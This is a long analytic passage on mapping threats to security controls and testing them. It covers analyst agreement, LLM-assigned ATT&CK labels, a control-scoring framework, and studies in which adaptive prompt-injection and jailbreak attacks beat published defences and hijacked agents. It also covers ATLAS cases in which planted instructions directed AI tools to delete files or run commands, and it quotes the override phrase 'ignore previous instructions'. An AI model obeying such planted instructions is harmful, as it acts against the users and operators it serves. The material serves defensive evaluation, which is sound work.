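kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts agree on 80% of sentences and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

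In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports, choosing from 211 techniques. When they first compared a sample of their work, agreement on some techniques was so low that they reviewed 981 sentences. After that, average kappa was 0.68, which researchers conventionally call substantial, but 49 of the 114 techniques they used still fell short of their target of 0.7. The two worked on the same project under the same supervisor, so analysts at different companies would probably agree less.

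*A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) reports a similar figure for two researchers who only had to judge whether existing ATT&CK labels were right, not choose labels from a list of 211. Their kappa was 0.67, on a version that gives partial credit for near misses, so the length of the list is probably not the main reason people disagree.

### Labels from language models

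A language model can label a report in seconds, and a company could use the same model for every report. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, tested three recent models on 45 records of malware running in a sealed-off test system. They compared the models' ATT&CK labels with a set that two analysts had agreed on. The measure was F1, which falls both when a model misses a correct label and when it adds a wrong one:

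F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

Claude Opus 4.8 found 227 of the 254 correct labels but also added 161 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.71. GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 each scored 0.72. Sigma, an open library of detection rules, scored 0.16.

Models with nearly equal scores can still produce quite different mappings. GLM 5.2 found 186 of the correct labels and added 74 wrong ones. A team using Claude would have had a longer list than one using GLM, with more mistakes to remove but fewer missing techniques.

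Vasan and colleagues conclude that the models have enough information about the techniques but have difficulty judging whether the evidence in a given record supports one. The analysts found masquerading, in which an attacker makes something malicious look legitimate, in 21 of the records, but all three models missed it. Models can therefore agree because they make the same mistake.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes how three models voted on the category of each of 6,639 incidents, the same number of incidents that OWASP used in its 2026 ranking. The analysis treats disagreement between the models as a sign that an incident is ambiguous. This is sensible, but an ambiguous incident will look clear if all three models make the same mistake.

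Ryan and colleagues got much lower scores from seven models that anyone can download. The best F1 was 0.22, or 0.32 when a model could look up ATT&CK's definitions. They tested mostly older models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2.5, on single sentences, so the scores aren't a good guide to what current models can do. According to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), models sometimes give the right technique name with the wrong number, or the reverse. This error is easy to fix however capable the model is, because a short script can check each pair against MITRE's list.

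Assessors still disagree when newer models are included. In *XPhysICS* (2026), a human reviewer and two GPT-6 models judged 116 proposed links between threats and industrial control systems. All three gave the same verdict on only 36. The human rejected 2 links as unsupported, while the models rejected 34 and 28. Part of the gap comes from where each assessor drew the line between "unsupported" and "insufficiently evidenced", since the human put 37 links in the second group. Nobody established the correct answers, so the test can't show whether the human was too lenient or the models too strict.

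### When a wrong label changes the controls

A wrong label does little harm if it still leads to the right control. This should happen fairly often, because one mitigation can apply to many techniques, and analysts tend to confuse similar techniques.

*Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 automated labelling methods on 90 reports about three well-known attacks, then compared the controls that followed from the automatic labels with those that followed from the correct ones. Up to a third of the wrong labels were for techniques similar to the right one. Even so, the best method led to only 77.1% of the right controls.

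That test used a small language model from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. Haque and colleagues' advice to read several reports on the same attack should still hold, because one report may describe how the attacker got in while another covers what they did next. Combining reports raised F1 by about 26%, and for most methods the improvement levelled off after 5 to 15 reports.

### Scoring a control from 0 to 3

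Two assessors who agree on the technique still have to judge the controls against it. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), of the University of Southampton, try to make this judgement repeatable by writing it down in advance.

They define 62 controls and give written conditions for scoring each one from 0 to 3. For access to a model's programming interface, for example, the scores are:

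- 0 if there is no login
- 1 for a basic login
- 2 if permissions depend on the user's role
- 3 for least privilege with multi-factor authentication

The assessor looks for evidence in specified files and gives a 0 if there is none. This leaves less room for flattering answers than SAFE-AI's interview questions do.

A written policy then links each ATLAS mitigation to some of these controls. Mandatory controls are ones that nothing else can replace. Compensating controls are alternatives to each other, so one good one is enough. The mitigation is as strong as the weaker of its weakest mandatory control and its best compensating control:

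strength = min(lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score)

If a mitigation has no controls of one kind, that part of the formula counts as 3.

Suppose a company wants to stop attackers from copying its model by sending it thousands of queries. One mitigation in its policy is to restrict queries. The mandatory controls for this are access rules, where the company scores 2, and keeping the interface on a protected part of the network, where it scores 3. The mitigation also has two compensating controls. These are a limit on the number of queries, which the company doesn't have (0), and abuse detection, for which it has only a simple alarm (1).

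strength = min(min(2, 3), max(0, 1)) = min(2, 1) = 1

The company then adds a query limit that adapts to each user's behaviour, which raises that score from 0 to 3.

strength = min(min(2, 3), max(3, 1)) = min(2, 3) = 2

The query limit makes up for the simple alarm. Improving the alarm would not raise the mitigation's score, because the access rules are now the limiting factor.

### From mitigations to techniques

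The policy also sorts the mitigations for each technique into core ones, which block the attack directly, and optional ones, which add further protection. Their strengths determine how feasible the technique remains. The assessor takes the first row that applies:

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 | A core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | A core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
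| 1 | A core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
| 0 | Every core mitigation has strength 3, and every optional one has at least 2 |

If restricting queries is the only mitigation for copying the model, the new query limit reduces the feasibility of that attack from 2 to 1. These levels describe how well the recorded controls hinder an attacker, not how likely anyone is to try.

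To summarise a whole system, Huang and colleagues multiply each technique's feasibility by its impact, also scored from 0 to 3, and add up the results:

index = sum of (feasibility × impact) over all techniques

A solver, a program that searches for inputs that break a rule, ran 302 checks on the scoring system and found no violations. Of these, 86 checked that every result stays between 0 and 3, 54 that every combination of scores gives an answer, 108 that the system picks the right row of the table, and 54 that improving a control never makes an attack more feasible.

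These are proofs about the arithmetic. A policy that made fire alarms the core defence against data poisoning could pass all the same checks.

### Five open-source projects

Huang and colleagues tried the method on five public software projects. Four are tools for building or running AI models, and the fifth, the Cassava Example, is a small demonstration that classifies cassava leaves. Public files contain no evidence for most of the 62 controls, so the researchers scored only 15 of them, which was enough to assess 54 techniques. They set the impact of every technique to 2 because they couldn't know how people use the software. The highest possible index was therefore 54 × 3 × 2, or 324.

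In the main test, they raised eight of the controls to 3 on paper and recalculated:

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

KServe's index fell by 14 because seven techniques went from feasibility 1 to 0. The worst-case technique didn't improve for KServe or any other project. Huang and colleagues explain that the most feasible attacks depend on core controls outside the eight they raised. KServe, for example, still had no abuse detection.

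The test involved no software changes or attacks. The solver had already shown that better scores can't raise feasibility, so the test could only measure how much the index fell, if at all.

In a smaller test, the researchers made copies of KServe and vLLM and added two controls, an automatic list of software components and an automatic scan for security flaws. When they scored the new files, the feasibility of one technique in each project fell from 1 to 0. This shows that the scores can change when real code changes, though again nobody tried an attack.

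The index is less reliable for comparing projects. Ultralytics did at least as well as TorchServe on all ten controls that apply to both, and better on six of them, yet its index is worse. The other five controls, which mostly protect a programming interface, don't apply to Ultralytics, but the calculation seems to have counted them as weak or missing, which worsened its index.

### Two assessors and thirty scores

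To test the written conditions, a second assessor scored the 15 controls for KServe and vLLM from the same files. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one point in 29. Kappa was 0.41, or 0.73 on a version that mostly penalises large differences.

Many of the disagreements were about practices that a project's documents describe but its files don't clearly show in use. For vulnerability scanning in KServe, one assessor gave 0 and the other 2. When the assessors couldn't settle a case by looking again, they kept the lower score.

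Huang and colleagues expect such small differences to have little effect on the final result, but they didn't recalculate the index with the second assessor's scores. A one-point difference can matter a lot at the bottom of the scale, because a core mitigation with strength 0 puts a technique at the highest feasibility. In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't.

Assessors may find it easier to judge written policies. In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026), two experienced researchers judged whether two organisations' policies covered SP 800-53 controls, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.71. They disagreed mainly about policies that met a control's purpose but left out some details, which one might call full coverage and the other partial. They judged only the policies' text, which is simpler than judging whether anyone follows the policies.

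### The judgements inside the policy

Even if two assessors agreed on every score, they could get different results from different policies. Huang and colleagues compared their own policy with a strict one, in which every control is mandatory, and a permissive one, in which any control can make up for the others. Here are all three, applied to the company that added a query limit and to KServe:

| Policy | How it sets a mitigation's strength | Company, before and after | KServe's index, before and after |
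|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weaker of the lowest mandatory and highest compensating score | 1, then 2 | 198, then 184 |
| Strict | Lowest score of all | 0, then 1 | 324, then 324 |
| Permissive | Highest score of all | 3, then 3 | 192, then 172 |

Before the company adds its query limit, the strict policy gives the attack the highest feasibility rating and the permissive policy gives it the lowest, even though the company's controls are the same in both cases. The strict policy also gives all five projects the maximum index of 324, before and after the improvements, so a manager using it would see no benefit from the work.

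Huang and colleagues recommend trying a policy on a few typical projects first. If it puts more than about 90% of techniques at feasibility 3 in most of them, it is too strict to be useful. This trial catches policies that can't distinguish good systems from bad, but a policy can pass and still be wrong about which controls matter.

With a fixed policy, an auditor who has the same files and scores will get the same index, and can trace a change in it to a particular control. But settling the policy's judgements in advance doesn't show that they are right. The company's policy assumes, for instance, that a good query limit makes up for poor detection of abuse. To test that, somebody would have to try to copy a model that has a good limit and poor detection.

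## Do the mapped controls stop attacks?

Controls can fail even when the mapping is complete and every assessor agrees on it. The surest way to test them is to attack them, as researchers have repeatedly done with the defences that companies put in or around language models, such as safety training and filters. How well ordinary controls such as access limits, software signing and logging work depends more on how each company sets them up, but case studies of past attacks give some idea of what these controls would have changed.

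### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model into breaking its developer's rules. Most of the teams that built these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, but such teams usually test with a fixed list of known attacks or with weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against the particular defence in place. These beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time:

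| Kind of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%. RPO: 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%. MetaSecAlign: 96%. StruQ: every case tested |
| Filters that check text going in or out | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| Hidden checks the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel: every case tested. MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

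Tests using fixed lists of attacks gave very different results. When Nasr and colleagues ran a standard set of known attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on the same kind of test. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 people, who found a way past every defence they faced.

This is awkward for threat-informed defence, because a team that tests its filter against a public collection of prompt injections is using a fixed list. If the filter passes, the team learns little except that it stops those prompts. That result still has some value, since Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and many attackers presumably copy prompts they found online. But the team shouldn't expect the filter to stop someone who keeps trying.

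Making the filter stricter doesn't solve the problem. Many of the texts that got through looked like ordinary office instructions, such as a note about which file to delete after moving a meeting. A filter that caught them would also hold up a lot of harmless mail. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

These percentages don't predict how often a criminal would succeed. The researchers had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests their attack program received the filter's confidence score after each try, which few outsiders would get. They tested whether anyone could break each defence and didn't try to measure the cost of an attack. They also used models that companies have since replaced, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

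All 12 defences depend on a model noticing or resisting malicious text. None of them removes any of an agent's permissions, so their failure isn't evidence against giving the agent the mail login that can't send email.

### Success rates against agents in 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, runs a public contest in which people try to hijack AI agents through the emails, documents and code the agents read. It built the contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

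An average over everyone's attempts includes many failed experiments, so it probably understates what a skilled attacker can do. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports much higher figures for the same Claude model on another Gray Swan test, which used only very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred.

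Newer models resist attacks much better. In July 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document reporting the developer's tests of the model. One test used 1,130 attacks from the Gray Swan contest that had worked well across different models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. The 15-attempt success rate was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

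Anthropic helped to build this test and ran the comparison itself, although it tested its own models without their extra safeguards and the others as their makers offer them. A bigger limitation is that the 1,130 attacks are a fixed list. Anthropic cites the work by Nasr and colleagues on this point, and also reports tests in which the attacker learns from earlier tries. These are the results for Opus 5 when it reasons before acting:

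| What the agent does | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code | 200 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 of 40, 4 of 40 |
| Operates a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 of 14, 1 of 14 |
| Browses the web | 10 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 of 129, 0 of 129 |

The average success rate per attempt can mislead, because the successes cluster. In the coding test with safeguards, about 14 of 8,000 attempts (0.18%) succeeded, all of them in four scenarios. The attacker succeeded about once in 55 attempts in those four, but never in 200 attempts at each of the other 36. A company's risk therefore depends on whether its own agent's situation resembles one of those four scenarios, which it can't know without testing the agent.

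Anthropic considers these tests generous to the attacker. Outsiders usually can't practise on a company's set-up, and every failed attempt raises the chance that somebody notices. But the automated attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, and one that had practised on Opus 5 might have done better.

The best result is for web browsing, where Anthropic switched on two safeguards together. One looks for hidden instructions in what the agent reads, and the other blocks dangerous actions. None of 1,290 attack attempts succeeded. Because both safeguards were on, the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Both rely on a program recognising a threat, so an attacker who could practise against them might still find a way through.

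### Progress from one model to the next

Anthropic's reported attack success rates have fallen quickly. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6, Anthropic's newest model in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic probably used a test of the same size as in July, when the attacker succeeded in only one scenario.

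The same model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A team that records a model as "tested against prompt injection" should therefore also record what the agent was doing during the test.

A newer model isn't always harder to trick. Without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5. The figure for an earlier version, Mythos Preview, was 5.9%, according to VentureBeat. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula criticizes Anthropic for disclosing this decline in resistance under a reassuring headline, and finds similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. With both safeguards on, none of the browser attacks worked against Mythos 5. But upgrading could make a company easier to attack if it runs the model without such safeguards.

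Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models Anthropic has released since July, roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Buyers can't easily compare suppliers, because each laboratory chooses its own tests. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered a single setting, with attacks OpenAI already knew about, and reported a score where higher is better. Tests also become less useful as models' scores near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to look for new attacks. Anthropic stopped reporting results on one benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, for the same reason.

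Public contests may give buyers better information. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies sell them, including any safeguards around the model.

### Three ATLAS cases in hindsight

ATLAS case studies are useful for assessing ordinary controls. For each one, a reader can ask which control was missing and whether it would have stopped the attack. But nobody reran these attacks with the missing control in place, and it is much easier to pick the right control when you already know what the attacker did.

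In the ShadowRay attack, the missing controls were a login on Ray's job system (AC-14 in SP 800-53) and a firewall to keep outsiders away from it (SC-7). Either control would very probably have stopped the attack, because the attackers had to reach the job system before they could steal anything. Somebody with a stolen password might still have got in.

Logging wouldn't have stopped the first job, but it could have shortened the attack. Mining cryptocurrency uses a lot of computing time, so a weekly check of who was using the machines should have exposed it long before seven months had passed.

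A company could have included access rules throughout its mapping and still been compromised if nobody had listed Ray's job system as needing a login.

Software signing would not have caught the file-deleting instructions that somebody added to a release of Amazon's coding assistant. A publisher signs a file so that users can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since. These instructions were already in the release when Amazon published it, so a signed release would have passed both checks. Signing helps when an attacker swaps the file later, for instance on a download site.

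CM-5 could have stopped this attack at an earlier step. It restricts who can make changes, and a second person could have read each change before release. Users could also have limited the damage by denying the assistant permission to delete files outside their current project.

Signing would have failed against the poisoned OpenClaw skill too. The researcher who wrote the skill also published it, so the signature would have been genuine. Removing the agent's ability to run commands would have stopped the attack, because the hidden instruction depended on it.

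In Microsoft's exercise, the red team needed many answers from the request-approving model to train its copy, so the obvious missing control is a limit on queries. Whether a limit would have stopped the attack depends on its size and on how many queries the copy needed. If the copy needed 10,000 queries and the limit was 1,000 a day, the team would have finished in ten days, or sooner with several accounts.

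Someone reading the query log might have noticed one account sending an unusual number of queries. A fixed cap on what the model could approve without human review would have been more dependable, because it would have limited the attacker's gain however good their copy of the model was.

In these cases, access limits appear effective, signing less so, and logging useful mostly for shortening an attack. But three cases are too few to rank the controls, and case studies are a skewed sample. An attack that a login stops usually doesn't become a case study, so nobody can use ATLAS to estimate how often logins stop attackers. Even if Ray had required a login, an attacker might have found another way in.

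### Companies with and without a mapping

The attack tests and case studies can show that a particular control works or fails. Because none of them compares companies that map threats to controls with companies that don't, they can't show that choosing controls from a catalogue leads to fewer break-ins.

A simple count of incidents at the two kinds of company would be hard to interpret. Companies that do this work are probably larger and spend more on security, so they might have fewer break-ins for other reasons. They probably also keep better logs and notice attacks that others miss, which would make their record look worse.

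A fairer study would take companies of similar size and budget and choose at random which start mapping this year and which wait until next year. The same red team would then attack all of them, without knowing which had started mapping. The researchers would count the attacks that worked, so the result wouldn't depend on each company's logs. The study would be expensive, and companies might not want to wait.

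### One weak detection fills the cell

Without such a study, many companies judge their defences by coverage, which they often show as a heatmap. The heatmap is a copy of the ATT&CK or ATLAS table in which the team colours green each technique it has a control or detection for. Managers like heatmaps because they can read them at a glance.

A cell turns green whether the detection behind it is weak or strong. Suppose two companies both colour the prompt injection cell green. One has a filter that looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker could get past by rewording a sentence. The other has blocked its agent from sending anything out, and raises an alert when the agent tries.

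Measuring coverage also encourages teams to do the wrong work. A team that spends a week adding a weak rule for each of five empty cells will improve its heatmap. Spending that week making one poor rule much better would leave the heatmap unchanged, even if the rule detects the technique attackers use most.

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes a way for teams to measure the implementation coverage and detection quality behind a green cell. Feffer leads detection work at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which developed the method with six member organisations, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike.

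An implementation is a distinct way of carrying out a technique. For example, attackers often set up a scheduled task, which makes Windows run their program at a chosen time. They can do this with the schtasks.exe command, with PowerShell (a Windows scripting tool), or by editing the Windows registry directly. A rule that detects only schtasks.exe will miss the registry edit. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the team's implementation coverage for that technique is 2/8.

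A detection rule's quality depends on its robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid setting off the rule. A rule that looks for a particular file name isn't robust, because the attacker can rename the file. Precision is how well the rule separates attacks from ordinary work. The file-name rule may be very precise, since nobody else uses that name. A rule that fires whenever anyone creates a scheduled task is hard to avoid, but it isn't precise, because administrators routinely create scheduled tasks in their ordinary work.

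### How the calculator works

The Center has built a free-standing tool, the Detection Coverage Calculator, that works out these measures from a team's rules. It reads rules in the Sigma format and identifies which log entries each rule relies on. It then looks up three things that the Center prepared in advance:

- a catalogue of implementations, with the steps each one requires
- a list of which Windows log fields record each step
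- a standard robustness and precision score for each field

The result is a spreadsheet showing which implementations the rules can detect and which they miss, with scores for the rules' quality. Two teams of assessors with the same rules should get the same answer.

The fraction still depends on how the technique is divided into methods. The Center used a language model to build the catalogue from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small attack tests. If the model split one method into two, a score of 2/8 could become 2/9 with no change in the defences. The fraction also leaves out any method that nobody has recorded, so a team with 8/8 could still miss an attack.

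The calculator also works from the text of the rules, without running an attack, so it doesn't show whether a company has switched on the logs that a rule needs or whether anyone reads the alerts. It is most useful for deciding what to test first. A team could start with the techniques that are green on its heatmap but for which its rules detect only one or two implementations.

So far the Center has mapped log fields only for Windows, and the method measures detections, not controls that prevent an attack. A team could still apply the idea to an AI system. Tarn's agent, for instance, can receive hidden instructions in an email, an attached document, a scanned invoice, a web page or a skill. A rule that searches the text of emails for suspicious phrases covers only one of these five routes, and it isn't robust.

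An alert whenever the agent emails an address that Tarn has never used before would cover all five, as long as the attacker wants the agent to email something out. The attacker couldn't avoid it by rewording the instruction. But it would also go off for every new customer, so Tarn would need someone to check the alerts each day.
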